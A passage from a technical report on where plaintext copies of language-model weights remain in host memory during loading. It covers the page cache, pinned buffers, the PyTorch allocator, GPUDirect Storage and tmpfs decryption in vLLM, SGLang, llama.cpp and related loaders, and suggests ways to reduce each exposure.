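| Default on NFS, if the model fits in 90% of available RAM | As for prefetch | As for prefetch | As for prefetch |

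None of these strategies clears the page cache afterwards.

Of the four loading methods, eager loading is the worst for protecting weights. It reads each whole file into the process's own memory before using it. vLLM recommends it for network file systems, where the scattered reads of a mapped load are slow, but warns that it uses more RAM. The increase can be large under tensor parallelism because each process reads the file separately. Eight processes loading a 5 GB shard hold at least 40 GB of weights in anonymous memory at once, in addition to the cached shard. All of that anonymous memory can go to swap. It may also stay with the process for a while after the tensors are freed, since PyTorch allocates memory tensor by tensor and the system's C library can keep freed blocks, as a contributor to *Found the fix for memory not being freed when switching models* explains.

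Prefetching fills the page cache on purpose. Background threads read each file from start to end in blocks and discard their copy of the data, but the page cache keeps the pages so that they are in RAM when the loader touches them. vLLM divides the files among its processes to avoid reading any of them twice.

Prefetching can put more of the model in a server's page cache than the server needs. Suppose two servers with eight GPUs each use pipeline parallelism, with each server running half of the layers. With lazy loading, each server caches roughly its own half. With prefetching, vLLM assigns the files in turn to all 16 processes, regardless of which layers the files contain, so each server also reads about half of the other server's files. If the model comes in many files sorted by layer, each server caches around three quarters of the model.

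vLLM turns on prefetching by itself when it finds the files on NFS, a common protocol for sharing files over a network. It adds up the file sizes and compares them with 90% of the RAM that the operating system reports as available. On a server with 1,000 GB available, it would prefetch a trillion-parameter model at 4.5 bits per weight (about 560 GB) but not the same model at 16 bits (2,000 GB). Choosing "lazy" explicitly switches the automatic prefetch off. The check in vLLM's *weight utils* recognises only NFS, so operators of other network file systems, such as Lustre, have to ask for prefetching themselves.

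A server with no weights on its own disk can therefore still fill its RAM with them a few seconds after startup, without anyone choosing this. Encryption on the file server does not prevent this, because the page cache of the machine that reads the files holds their decrypted contents.

If a model has no safetensors files, vLLM falls back to PyTorch's older format and by default loads those checkpoints into CPU memory first. The "npcache" format converts such a checkpoint and stores the result on disk to speed up later starts. This second set of weight files has its own pages in the page cache, and deleting the original files does not remove it.

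vLLM can also use IBM's fastsafetensors, which kept weights out of the page cache when it read them through GPUDirect Storage. But vLLM turns GPUDirect Storage off whenever more than one GPU shares the loading, because starting it would set up unwanted state on every GPU in the server. It also falls back to ordinary reads, with a logged warning, if GPUDirect Storage is unavailable. The largest models always need several GPUs, so for them fastsafetensors under vLLM leaves a full copy in the page cache, as it did in IBM's tests without the feature.

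With the "ipc_cache" format, a separate background program keeps the finished weights in GPU memory, and a restarted server connects to them there. An operator can then drop the host's cached copy after the first load and still have fast restarts, as long as the background program keeps running.

### SGLang's options

SGLang, another widely used open-source serving program, gives operators more direct control over the cached copy. According to its list of server options, `--weight-loader-drop-cache-after-load` calls `posix_fadvise` with `POSIX_FADV_DONTNEED` on each safetensors shard after loading it. The previous section described this request to drop cached pages. The option is off by default.

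It also limits how much of the model is in the cache at once, since early shards can leave the cache before later ones are read. Under tensor parallelism, though, a shard can leave completely only after every process has unmapped it. SGLang can also prefetch files in background threads. Combining the two options looks risky because a thread that has fallen behind could read a shard back into the cache after the loader has dropped it.

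Another option turns off mapping for safetensors files. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation*, the safetensors library offers the same choice, with `mmap` as the default and `pread`, an ordinary read call, as the alternative. Reading a file this way puts a copy in anonymous memory as well as in the page cache, so it is worse than mapping during loading. Its advantage after loading is that no forgotten tensor can keep the file mapped and stop the kernel from dropping its pages.

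`--delete-ckpt-after-loading` deletes the model files once the model is running, which normally removes their cached pages too.

### Direct reads with InstantTensor

InstantTensor is a safetensors loader from the company ScitiX AI and a laboratory at Peking University. vLLM supports it as a loading format. For files on ordinary disks, InstantTensor uses direct I/O by default, so its reads add nothing to the page cache. It reads weights from storage into pinned staging buffers in host memory, then transfers them to the GPU and reuses the buffers.

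InstantInfer, a modified version of vLLM by Yuan and colleagues from the same group, loads weights in the same way. They report that its buffers used 4 GB of host memory for DeepSeek-R1 on eight GPUs. The model's files total roughly 690 GB, judging by the loading times and speeds that vLLM publishes, so the buffers hold about 0.6% of the weights at any moment. InstantInfer frees the buffers as soon as loading ends.

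Bypassing the cache need not make loading slower. In the published benchmark, InstantTensor loaded DeepSeek-R1 in 15.3 seconds, while the standard safetensors loader took 160 seconds. Yuan and colleagues also compared loading from fast network storage with loading from RAM. The standard loader was 4.5 to 7.1 times faster from RAM, so its users have a strong reason to keep the weights cached. InstantInfer was only 1.4 to 1.8 times faster from RAM, because it already used most of the network storage's bandwidth.

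Several settings undo the benefit. ScitiX recommends *InstantTensor*'s buffered mode, which goes through the page cache, for models that a server loads repeatedly within a short time. Another setting, off by default, keeps the staging buffers pinned until the process ends so that the next load can reuse them. InstantTensor maps files on tmpfs because they are already in RAM.

If the file system supports none of the methods the operator has allowed, InstantTensor stops with an error. This is safer than silently switching to buffered reads, but this check cannot detect when the kernel itself silently falls back to the page cache, as it does for some fscrypt files.

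### llama.cpp's load modes

llama.cpp often runs part of a model on the CPU, so for some weights the mapped file is the working copy. Debian's *llama-server* manual page lists five load modes: `none`, `mmap` (the default), `mlock`, `mmap+mlock` and `dio`. Older versions had a separate switch for each feature.

With llama.cpp's `mmap` mode, CPU-side weights stay in the mapped file and the GPU's share is copied out of it. With `none`, llama.cpp reads the file normally, which leaves a copy in the page cache and also puts the CPU-side weights in anonymous memory. The two `mlock` modes lock weights in RAM so that the kernel can't swap or compress them. This keeps plaintext off the swap device, but the kernel also can't evict the locked pages until the process unlocks them or exits. `dio` uses direct I/O where available, so an operator should check that it took effect.

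llama.cpp releases part of the mapping once the GPU has its weights. In 2025 versions of the source code, the loader noted the first and last position in each file of any tensor that stayed in the mapping for the CPU. After loading, it unmapped everything before and after that range. If no tensor in a file stayed on the CPU side, it unmapped the whole file. If one near the start and one near the end did, everything between them remained mapped, including layers that were already on the GPU. As with safetensors, the unmapped pages remained in the page cache.

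The manual page also describes an option for spreading work across the memory banks of a large server. If llama.cpp has run before without that option, the manual recommends dropping the system's page cache first. Otherwise, pages cached during the earlier run would stay where they were in RAM after that process exited.

By default, llama.cpp also repacks weights into a layout that suits the CPU better. A repacked tensor no longer matches the bytes in the file, so it needs separate memory, and the original can also remain in the page cache. The saving Justine described in 2023 no longer applies to those tensors.

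## Buffers that carry weights from host memory to the GPU

Weights usually pass through a pinned buffer just before reaching the GPU. The buffer belongs to either the driver or the loading program. It tends to hold much less of the model than the page cache does, although some loading code pins the whole model. Programs often keep pinned memory until they exit.

### Why the driver copies weights before sending them

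DMA needs a source that stays pinned until the transfer ends, so the driver copies unpinned weights into its staging buffer. It could instead pin the program's own pages for the length of one transfer, but that typically takes longer than copying the data, according to an answer in *Cpu-to-gpu data transfer query*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, therefore always copies unpinned data first.

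The time saved by pinning memory depends on the machine. NVIDIA's *How to Optimize Data Transfers in CUDA C/C++*, an older guide, reports that a laptop transferred 2.3 GB per second from ordinary memory and 5.8 GB per second from pinned memory. On a desktop with a faster CPU, the rates were 5.4 and 6.2 GB per second. In *A guide on good usage of non_blocking and pin_memory() in PyTorch*, Moens found that transferring a 4 MB tensor took 0.37 milliseconds from ordinary memory and 0.31 from pinned memory.

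Those times exclude the pinning itself. When Moens included it, pinning and sending the tensor took 0.43 milliseconds. Pinning and sending 1,000 tensors of that size, 4 GB in all, took 564 milliseconds, compared with 389 for sending them from ordinary memory. PyTorch's `pin_memory()` also creates a new tensor and leaves the original where it was. A loader that calls it on every weight can therefore be slower than one that leaves pinning to the driver, and it makes an extra plaintext copy. Pinning saves time mainly when a program reuses the same buffer many times or needs the transfer to run alongside other work.

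### The driver's staging buffer

NVIDIA documents the staging step, but apparently not the buffer's size or when the driver frees it. The best available figure comes from a contributor to another NVIDIA forum thread, *Does pageable memory have higher memory consumption than pinned memory?*, who had tried to measure the buffer several years earlier and vaguely remembered 4 MB. The contributor expected the size to change between driver versions. As far as they knew, the driver allocates one buffer once, though it might keep one or two for each GPU.

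The forum account is more plausible than a literal reading of NVIDIA's older guide, which describes the driver allocating a temporary pinned array when a transfer begins. Allocating pinned memory takes milliseconds, according to ezyang, while Moens's 4 MB transfer from ordinary memory took well under one millisecond. An answer in *cudaMemcpyAync with pageable memory overlap with kernal* also describes a pinned buffer that the CUDA runtime maintains.

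If the buffer is 4 MB, the 32 MiB example matrix is copied to the GPU in about eight pieces, and the whole 8-billion-parameter model in about 4,000. Each piece overwrites an earlier one, so at the end of loading the buffer holds the last 4 MB, or 0.025% of the model. With eight processes, each feeding its own GPU, the server probably has at least eight such buffers, or about 32 MB in total.

The last few megabytes of weights could stay in the driver's buffer for a long time, because a serving program does not necessarily send later data through it. According to ezyang, vLLM creates about twenty pinned buffers at startup to hold each step's inputs and reuses them until it exits. Inputs go straight from these buffers to the GPU, so they do not overwrite anything in the driver's buffer.

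A defender concerned about this small remnant could send the GPU a large block of zeros from ordinary memory after loading. This should overwrite the staging buffer, but there is no documented way to confirm that it does, and NVIDIA warns programmers not to rely on undocumented behaviour. The page cache is a higher priority because it can hold thousands of times more of the model.

### How PyTorch keeps pinned blocks

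Programs that pin their own memory often do so through PyTorch, which has a separate allocator for pinned host memory. ezyang explained how the allocator works in an August 2026 post. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted the post and ezyang edited it, so its account is worth comparing with the source code. Supermodel Tools' *CachingHostAllocatorImpl Class* contains a copy of that code from March 2026.

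When a program requests a pinned tensor, the allocator rounds the size up to the next power of two and looks for a free block of that size. If there is none, it allocates new pinned memory through CUDA. When the program starts a non-blocking copy to the GPU, the command returns before the transfer finishes, and the allocator records which stream (a queue of GPU work) is using the block.

When the program deletes the tensor, the GPU may still be reading from the block. If another tensor reused the block then, the GPU could silently receive the wrong weights. The allocator therefore places an event, a kind of marker, in each stream that used the block. Once the GPU has passed every marker, the allocator can add the block to a free list for new tensors to use. The block's pages stay locked in RAM throughout, and by default PyTorch does not return them to the operating system, however long they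 go unused.

The post demonstrates this with a 256 MiB pinned tensor. The program creates the tensor, deletes it, waits for the GPU to finish any outstanding work, and finally empties the pinned-memory cache. After each step it prints how much memory the allocator owns and how much of that the program has checked out. In a program that pins nothing else, the figures should be:

| After this step | Owned by the allocator | Checked out by the program | Calls that free pinned memory |
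|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the tensor | 256 MiB | 256 MiB | 0 |
| Deleting the tensor | 256 MiB | 0 | 0 |
| Emptying the pinned cache | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the second step, the program has no tensor left and can no longer reach the data through PyTorch, but all 65,536 pages are still in RAM. If the tensor had held weights, a privileged reader could still find them there.

The checked-out figure in the middle column may be wrong in some versions. The example tensor never goes to the GPU, so the allocator has no events to wait for and puts the tensor's memory on the free list immediately. In the March 2026 code, that path does not reduce the checked-out figure, so a version built from it could still report 256 MiB. The owned figure, which PyTorch calls `allocated_bytes`, is the better one for defenders to watch because it falls only when the allocator gives memory back.

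### What a cached block contains

The allocator does not overwrite blocks between uses. In the March 2026 code, freeing a block only changes its records and moves it to a queue or list, and allocating one returns its address without changing its contents. An older release, which Gemfury's *CachingHostAllocator.h* reproduces, also leaves the contents unchanged. The weights therefore stay in a cached block until a later tensor overwrites them.

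A later tensor may overwrite only part of a reused block. Every request above 16 MiB and up to 32 MiB gets a 32 MiB block, so a 20 MiB tensor placed in the block that last held the example matrix overwrites the first 20 MiB and leaves the final 12 MiB of the matrix intact. The older release could leave much more behind, because it allocated the smallest free block that was large enough, even if it was far larger than the request. If the only free block was 256 MiB, a tensor of a few kilobytes would be placed there and leave nearly all of the old contents intact.

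The newer code also reuses the most recently freed block of a given size first. If a program briefly needs ten blocks of one size and then uses only one at a time, it will keep reusing the same block. The other nine can hold their old weights for as long as the process runs.

How much of the model ends up in these blocks depends on how many pinned tensors exist at once. Llama 3 8B, for example, has tensors of only five sizes, which need blocks of 1 GiB, 128 MiB, 32 MiB, 8 MiB and 8 KiB. A loader that pins one tensor at a time and waits for its transfer to finish before pinning the next needs only one block of each size, about 1.2 GiB in total. After loading, these blocks hold the last tensor of each size, about 8% of the model.

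A loader that starts transfers without waiting for earlier ones to finish may need several blocks of each size. The worst case is code that pins every tensor, starts all the transfers and waits only once at the end. Even after the program deletes its pinned tensors, the allocator keeps a complete copy of the model on its free lists. Rounding can make the pinned area larger than the model. ezyang gives the example of a 100 GB request that takes up 128 GB.

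### Releasing pinned memory

The most direct remedy is `torch.accelerator.empty_host_cache()`, which has been public since PyTorch 2.12. Versions from 2.5 on have a private equivalent for NVIDIA GPUs. According to PyTorch's *torch.accelerator.memory.empty_host_cache*, the function releases all cached pinned memory that is not in use. A program can call it safely at any time, but it skips blocks whose transfers are unfinished. To release everything, a loader should delete its pinned tensors, wait for the GPU transfers to finish, and then call the function. Under tensor parallelism, each process has its own allocator and must make its own call.

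The similarly named `torch.cuda.empty_cache()` does not release pinned host memory, because it empties PyTorch's cache of GPU memory. In a PyTorch forum thread titled *Is there any way to make pinned CPU tensors released back to the OS immediately?*, a user described creating a 1 GiB pinned tensor and deleting it, then calling `torch.cuda.empty_cache()`, running Python's garbage collector and asking the C library to return its unused memory. None of this released the pinned memory, and a reply directed the user to the host allocator instead. A loading script that ends with the GPU version of the call may appear to free its memory, but it leaves every pinned block in place.

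PyTorch can also release large blocks automatically. With the setting `pinned_max_cached_size_mb:512`, the allocator frees any block above 512 MB once its transfers have finished. Despite its name, the setting limits the size of each cached block, not the total size of the cache. For Llama 3 8B, the allocator would release the 1 GiB block and keep the others. If a loader had pinned all the model's 32 MiB matrices at once, the allocator would keep all of their blocks.

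It is also unclear how soon the allocator would release the last blocks of a load. In the March 2026 code, it normally checks for finished transfers only when the program requests more pinned memory or empties the cache. An optional background thread checks about every 0.1 milliseconds, but PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* lists it as off by default. If the automatic release relies on the same checks, a server that pins nothing more after loading could keep its last large block indefinitely. Calling `empty_host_cache()` once at the end of loading avoids relying on automatic release.

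None of these controls covers every kind of pinned memory. PyTorch can optionally reserve one large pinned segment at startup for small requests, and its allocator never releases that segment while the process runs. Programs can also pin existing memory without PyTorch's allocator by calling CUDA's `cudaHostRegister`, but they must then unpin it themselves with `cudaHostUnregister`. That call unlocks the pages without erasing them, so if the program doesn't free or overwrite plaintext weights, the kernel may later write a copy of them to swap on disk.

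Freeing pinned memory doesn't necessarily erase it either. An early version of the allocator, in an Android repository that Google hosts, empties its cache by passing each unused block to CUDA's release function without overwriting it first. To be sure that the weights are gone, a loader would have to fill each pinned tensor with zeros before deleting it. It would have to wait until the transfer finishes, because changing a pinned tensor too early can corrupt the data that reaches the GPU, as Moens warns. Zeroing a tensor also doesn't clear any part of the block past the tensor's end, which may still hold bytes from an older tensor.

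ezyang argues that programs should rarely give pinned memory back. Most of those that use it need the same buffers at every step, so they would free memory only to spend milliseconds pinning it again. CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU work that a program replays, make freeing even harder because the recording contains the buffers' addresses. This is a good reason to keep vLLM's input buffers, but it does not apply to buffers that a server used only to load weights. The post itself makes an exception for programs that move from one phase of work to another with different needs. If a server loads one model and then serves it for weeks, it loses nothing by releasing its loading buffers.

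A server normally pins some host memory for request input buffers, so the presence of pinned memory does not prove that weights remain there. A pinned total close to the size of the model is a much stronger sign that they do, although some servers deliberately keep a pinned backup of the whole model.

### How much of the model a loader's buffers hold

Some loaders manage their own buffers. For these, the largest share of the model that the buffers can hold at once is:

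share = number of buffers × size of each buffer ÷ size of the model

Reading with many threads is faster than reading with one, and the simplest design gives each thread its own buffer. Sixteen 256 MiB buffers would hold 4 GiB in total, about 27% of a 16 GB model but less than 1% of a 560 GB model. After loading, each buffer would still hold the last piece its thread read, so the leftover weights would come from up to sixteen places in the model.

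Adding threads speeds up loading only up to a point. In NVIDIA's tests of its Run:ai Model Streamer, loading Llama 3 8B from a cloud SSD took 47.6 seconds with one thread, 14.4 with four and 14.3 with sixteen. If each thread had its own buffer, going from four to sixteen would have quadrupled the plaintext in the buffers and saved only 0.1 seconds. On a faster SSD, the times stopped improving at eight threads.

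The Run:ai streamer avoids this trade-off because its threads read into a CPU-side buffer whose total size an operator can cap with `memory_limit`. The example in vLLM's *Loading models with Run:ai Model Streamer* sets the cap to 5,368,709,120 bytes (5 GiB), which is about a third of the size of Llama 3 8B and 1% of a 560 GB model. SGLang's *Loading Models from Object Storage* gives the default only as "system-dependent", so operators who want a known upper bound should set one. The cap applies only to the streamer's buffer. Ordinary reads from a local file still fill the page cache, and if the buffer is not pinned, the weights also pass through the driver's staging buffer.

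CoreWeave's Tensorizer, which NVIDIA included in the same tests, sends the model to the GPU tensor by tensor as it arrives from cloud storage, so it too avoids holding the entire model in host memory before the transfer begins. Its fastest run from the first SSD took 16.1 seconds, so limiting the host copy did not make it much slower than NVIDIA's streamer. Tensorizer requires operators to convert their weights to its own format.

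*RTP-LLM* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loader in Alibaba's serving program of the same name. The loader keeps one buffer and refills it for each file. Alibaba's engineers built it by wrapping IBM's fastsafetensors library in a class. The original library allocated and pinned new memory for each file, which took 600 milliseconds for every 2 GB. At that rate, a 100 GB model would need 30 seconds of pinning, shared among the processes that load it.

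A loader may reuse one pinned buffer for speed, but doing so also leaves less weight data in host memory after loading. When a loader allocates new memory for every file and then frees it, the entire model passes through pages that return to the kernel, possibly with weights still in them. With a single reused buffer, each file overwrites the one before, so at the end the buffer holds only the last file and perhaps the tail of an earlier, longer one. Overwriting the buffer once then clears everything this route left in pinned memory.

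RTP-LLM assigns each file to one process, which reads it once and broadcasts its tensors to the others, whereas under eager loading in vLLM every process reads every file. An RTP-LLM process's buffer can therefore hold whole tensors, including slices that its own GPU does not need. The loader also reads each file in order, partly to make good use of the storage system's file caching, so the server may hold other plaintext copies besides the one in the buffer. Tan and colleagues report that RTP-LLM loaded models 1.4 to 6.3 times as fast as vLLM and SGLang, but several other changes contributed to the speedup.

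The size of a loader's buffers matters most in designs like InstantTensor's, whose direct reads add no complete copy to the page cache.

### Moving data from the drive to the GPU directly

GPUDirect Storage removes the host buffer, so a file's contents reach the GPU without passing through host memory. In an ordinary read, the drive's DMA engine writes the data to host memory, and the GPU's DMA engine then fetches it from there. With GPUDirect Storage, the GPU exposes part of its memory at PCIe addresses, and the kernel gives the drive one of those addresses as the destination. The CPU still locates the file's blocks on the drive and issues the commands.

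A loader may still read a safetensors file's header in the ordinary way to find where each tensor begins. This puts the tensors' names and shapes, but no weights, in host memory. The names and shapes can reveal something about the model's design.

A program must request GPUDirect Storage explicitly through NVIDIA's cuFile interface, because an ordinary copy command never uses it. According to an answer in *Cpu-to-gpu data transfer query*, GPUDirect Storage also needs a suitable storage software stack and arrangement of drives and GPUs within the server. In IBM's tests, an unsuitable arrangement slowed the loading of Bloom.

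cuFile has a compatibility mode that reads through host memory when the direct path is unavailable. The model then loads correctly but leaves plaintext in host memory after all. Operators who depend on the direct path for security should turn this mode off, so that an unsupported read fails, and check the page cache after a trial load. vLLM's own fallback has the same effect, as does its decision to turn the feature off when several GPUs share the loading.

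### Where decryption can happen instead

Direct loading conflicts with dm-crypt and ordinary fscrypt, which decrypt on the CPU. With direct loading, either the drive or the GPU has to decrypt the weights.

Self-encrypting drives are an established product. The drive's controller encrypts everything it writes and decrypts everything it reads, so plaintext leaves the drive and can travel directly to the GPU. Neither the file system nor cuFile needs to support the encryption.

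An unlocked self-encrypting drive decrypts data for anyone who can read from it, including someone with root access. Many of these drives can lock a range of their storage again while the server is running. If an operator unmounts the weight volume and locks that range after loading, the server has no readable weight file, and the direct read leaves no copy in the page cache. Every restart then requires the unlocking key again.

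Decrypting the weights on the GPU would keep them encrypted all the way from the drive to the GPU. Ciphers such as AES in counter mode suit a GPU because a program can decrypt each 16-byte block independently. The example matrix has about 2.1 million such blocks, which thousands of GPU threads could share. The operator would have to encrypt the weight file itself in a format that the GPU program can decrypt. dm-crypt's format would be awkward because the GPU would have to reproduce the volume's sector-by-sector encryption.

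Unless the GPU can receive the decryption key over a protected channel, the key passes through host memory, where a privileged reader could copy its 32 bytes and decrypt the entire file. But an operator can overwrite 32 bytes much more reliably than a plaintext copy of the weights scattered across millions of pages.

The public descriptions of fastsafetensors, InstantTensor, RTP-LLM and the Run:ai streamer do not include decryption on the GPU, so an operator would probably have to build it. NVIDIA GPUs in confidential-computing mode decrypt incoming data in hardware, but the confidential virtual machine that sends the data first encrypts it from plaintext in its own memory. The mode therefore protects the weights while they cross the link but leaves a plaintext copy in the virtual machine's memory.

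For weights encrypted in software, a small reusable buffer is easier to deploy than either form of direct loading. A loader can read ciphertext from the file, decrypt 64 MiB at a time into pinned memory, copy each chunk to the GPU, and wait for the transfer to finish before reusing the buffer. The page cache then holds only ciphertext, and the buffer holds at most about 0.4% of a 16 GB model at a time.

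## Decrypting to a RAM-backed file system or to process memory

Decrypting weights in small chunks requires a custom loader. vLLM, SGLang and other common inference servers load ordinary weight files, so if a company encrypts its weights with its own program and key, another program has to decrypt them before an unmodified server can load them. That program can write the plaintext to tmpfs, a file system that keeps its files in RAM. The server then reads the model from an ordinary path, without anyone saving a plaintext file to disk. However, tmpfs holds the whole model at once and keeps it until someone removes it.

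### The tmpfs method, step by step

A helper program first fetches the encrypted files. If it saves them to disk, the page cache fills with ciphertext, which is harmless without the key. If it saves them to the tmpfs that will also hold the decrypted files, the server needs RAM for two full-size copies, one encrypted and one plaintext.

The helper then obtains the key, often from a service that checks the machine before releasing it. In a design Red Hat describes, the serving software already has the encrypted model, and a separate trusted cluster supplies only the key.

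Next, the helper decrypts the files and writes the plaintext to tmpfs. It can do this through a small buffer, so its own memory holds little plaintext at a time, but the files on tmpfs grow to the full size of the model. These files remain after the helper exits because they belong to the file system.

The operator starts the server with the tmpfs directory as its model path. Once every process has loaded its share of the weights, the operator or a script deletes the files. Deleting them too early makes the load fail, since loaders usually open the files one after another. SGLang has an option to delete the checkpoint once the model is running, so no separate script is needed to time the deletion.

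### Why the kernel cannot drop the files

According to the Linux kernel's *Tmpfs*, a tmpfs file system is stored entirely in the page cache and, optionally, in swap. A tmpfs file therefore has no separate cached copy.

Tmpfs developed from ramfs, a simpler file system with no disk behind it. Ramfs pages therefore never become clean, and the kernel can never discard them (Landley, 2005, *Ramfs, rootfs and initramfs*). Tmpfs added a size limit and the ability to move pages to swap, which writes plaintext to disk. The `noswap` mount option, available since Linux 6.4 according to the Linux manual's *tmpfs(5)*, turns swapping off.

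Methods that clear disk files from the page cache, including `drop_caches`, `POSIX_FADV_DONTNEED` and the SGLang option that relies on it, do not free the memory used by tmpfs files. Memory pressure does not remove these files either. When RAM runs out, the kernel normally kills a process, but that does not delete the files. The kernel documentation warns that a machine with oversized tmpfs file systems will deadlock for this reason. By default, each tmpfs can grow to half of the machine's RAM, so a 140 GB model needs either 280 GB of RAM or a higher limit.

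A loader that maps a tmpfs file adds no copy, however many processes it uses, because the mappings point to the file's own pages. A loader that reads the file into a buffer creates another copy, and vLLM's eager strategy does this in every process.

AWS's shared-memory design for Llama 3.1 405B used the same mechanism, because Linux implements shared memory with an internal tmpfs. That design could hold two plaintext copies of the weights because the files on disk were also unencrypted. When the files on disk are encrypted, only the tmpfs copy is plaintext.

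### What ends a tmpfs copy

The kernel frees the pages of a tmpfs file once the file has no name in any directory and no process has it open or mapped. These conditions can be met in any order.

As on disk, deleting an open file removes only its name. The file remains until its last descriptor (a process's handle on an open file) is closed, according to the Linux manual's *unlink(2)*.

A mapping holds its own reference to the file, a rule that Jackson (2012) quotes in *Advice on mmap() "feature"* after running into its effects in his own program. If a forgotten CPU-side tensor still uses the mapping, the whole deleted file stays in RAM on tmpfs until the process drops the tensor or exits. This does more harm than it would with a file on disk, whose pages the kernel may still evict under memory pressure.

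Comparing `du` with `df` shows whether deleted weights still occupy memory. `du` adds up the files it can find by name, while `df` reports how much of the file system is in use. If `df` still shows 140 GB after deletion and `du` shows almost nothing, a process is still holding the deleted files. The operator can also try to reduce the tmpfs size limit to a few megabytes. This fails if the weights are still there, because Linux does not allow a limit below the current contents. If it succeeds, the new limit prevents anyone from accidentally refilling the directory.

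A more forceful remedy is to truncate each file to zero length before deleting it. On Linux this normally frees the pages even while a process has them mapped, although the *mmap(2)* manual page leaves the effect on mapped pages unspecified. A process that later accesses the removed part receives an error signal and usually crashes. Truncation would therefore be harmless if the mapping holds only unused tensors, but it would usually crash a server that still runs some layers from the mapping.

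Unmounting a tmpfs discards everything in it at once. According to the Linux manual's *umount(8)*, an ordinary unmount fails while the file system is busy, for example because a file on it is open. A lazy unmount avoids the error, but according to *umount(2)*, it hides the directory immediately and completes the real unmount only once the file system is no longer busy. A cleanup script that uses the lazy form can therefore report success while the whole model is still in RAM. Neither `df` nor `du` shows the files at that point, so the operator has to check the system-wide "Shmem" figure, which covers all tmpfs files and shared memory. If the host and a container have both mounted the same tmpfs, its contents disappear only when both mounts are gone.

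### Files that stay as long as the container

In practice, operators often skip the deletion, which is easy to do in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many servers. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and each pod runs on a single server, or node. A pod can have a temporary shared directory called an emptyDir volume, and if the operator sets its medium to "Memory", Kubernetes mounts a tmpfs. According to Kubernetes' *Volumes*, the data survives a container crash and is deleted only when the pod leaves the node. A pod that serves one model for three months could therefore hold a second copy of the weights in RAM that whole time.

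In a typical arrangement, an init container decrypts the model into the shared volume and exits before the main container starts. According to *KEP-6030*, a Kubernetes proposal for resizing such volumes in running pods, the files continue to count towards the pod's total memory, but reading them does not normally count towards the main container's limit. Someone who monitors only the main container could therefore see modest memory use and miss a complete copy of the model in the shared volume.

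The same proposal notes that files remain in memory if the kernel kills the container that wrote them for using too much RAM. An init container that dies partway through decryption therefore leaves a partial model behind. The pod's memory limit has to cover the entire model as well as the server's own needs. As a stable feature since version 1.32, Kubernetes caps the volume at the pod's memory allowance, or at a lower limit if the operator sets one (*KEP-1967*). Deleting the weight files after loading frees this memory, which gives operators a reason to do it besides security.

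Operators leave the files in place mainly so that the server can restart. When the serving container crashes, Kubernetes restarts it in the same pod without rerunning the finished init container. If a script has deleted the weights, the new server fails each time it starts because the directory is empty. Nothing in normal operation prompts operators to reconsider leaving the files there.

An operator can avoid the trade-off by moving decryption into the serving container's start command, so that every restart repeats it, or by having a controller delete the whole pod after a crash and create a new one. Both approaches depend on the key service, so the model cannot restart while that service is down. Decryption itself adds little delay. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an encrypted weight format, reports decrypting a tensor of about 300 MiB in 0.055 seconds. At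 that rate, one thread could decrypt 140 GB in about 25 seconds. Fetching the ciphertext again may take much longer, unless the operator keeps it on a local disk, where it is safe to leave.

Alibaba Cloud's *Securely Deploy vLLM Inference Services in ACK Heterogeneous Confidential Computing Clusters* describes another way to make restarts easy. The customer encrypts the model with gocryptfs, which encrypts directories file by file. Helper containers run alongside an unmodified vLLM container, and one of them, Cachefs, decrypts the files and mounts them where vLLM expects its model. Gocryptfs normally decrypts data as a program reads it. If Cachefs does the same, the plaintext goes into ordinary page-cache pages that the kernel can drop, which is an improvement on tmpfs. But the helpers run as long as the server does, so anyone who can open files in the serving container can read the decrypted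 model during that whole time.

### Decrypting a whole file into a buffer

A program that controls its own loading can decrypt a model directly into its own memory, without writing the decrypted files to a file system. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, documents this method for its own format, which stores a model's structure in one file and its weights in another. The program decrypts both files into a temporary block of memory and calls a function that reads the model from there. OpenVINO doesn't provide encryption, so the program relies on tools such as OpenSSL for that.

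If the program decrypts straight into a buffer in its own memory, the plaintext is in anonymous memory and never enters the page cache. Other users cannot open it as a file, and it disappears from the process when the program frees the buffer, exits or crashes, whereas tmpfs files remain after a crash. The kernel can swap the buffer out unless the program locks it.

The peak is still the whole model, because a single file holds all the weights. OpenVINO's example passes the weights by address, without copying them, so the program must keep the buffer at least until OpenVINO has compiled the model for its device. The example stores the weights in a C++ vector. If the decryption code appends data piece by piece, the vector repeatedly moves its contents to a larger block and frees the old one without erasing the weights in it. Reserving the full size at the start avoids these leftover copies.

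The method needs a program that accepts weights from memory, so it doesn't work with an unmodified vLLM server. According to the 2023 version of the guide, even OpenVINO could not load an ONNX model's weights from memory if they were stored in a separate file.

### Decrypting one tensor at a time

CryptoTensors, which Zhu and colleagues published in December 2025, extends the safetensors format so that a loader can decrypt each tensor separately. The header stays readable, so programs can still look up tensor names, shapes and positions. Each tensor has its own random key, and a master key encrypts those keys. AES-GCM ciphertext is the same length as the plaintext, and the header stores the extra values needed for decryption and for detecting changes, so every tensor keeps its offset in the data section. Encryption adds about 0.25 KB per tensor to the file, or 178 KB for the 707 tensors of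 Qwen3-32B.

When a program opens such a file, the library checks a digital signature on the header, evaluates any usage rules in it and obtains the master key. The library decrypts each tensor when the program first requests it and keeps the result in memory, so later requests are faster.

This should limit plaintext to a few tensors, but the prototype uses more memory than its design requires. Loading a tensor of about 300 MiB used nearly 900 MiB of memory at the peak. The library copies the ciphertext into one buffer, decrypts it into a second and copies the result into a Python object. The second buffer and the Python object together hold roughly 600 MiB of plaintext. Decryption took 14% of the loading time, and copying took nearly all the rest.

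Keeping decrypted tensors has a larger effect on peak memory. When Zhu and colleagues read every tensor of Qwen3-32B through the library, peak memory reached about 195 GB for a model of about 65 GB. In that test, decrypting tensor by tensor did not prevent a full plaintext copy from accumulating in the process. The paper's threat model is an attacker who has the file but not the key, so limiting plaintext in memory was not its main purpose.

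Real loaders did better. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, encryption added about 3.5 GB of CPU memory for the 8-billion-parameter model and only slightly more for the 32-billion-parameter one. This is probably because Transformers finishes with one weight file before starting the next, and the library discards the decrypted tensors along with each file.

In vLLM, encryption raised peak CPU memory by less than 3% on average, but the peak may not reflect how much memory the decrypted weights occupy. vLLM already used over 10 GB of CPU memory for the smallest model, whose weights take up little more than 1 GB, so its peak probably comes from some other stage of startup. Several gigabytes of decrypted weights could therefore exist during loading without raising the peak.

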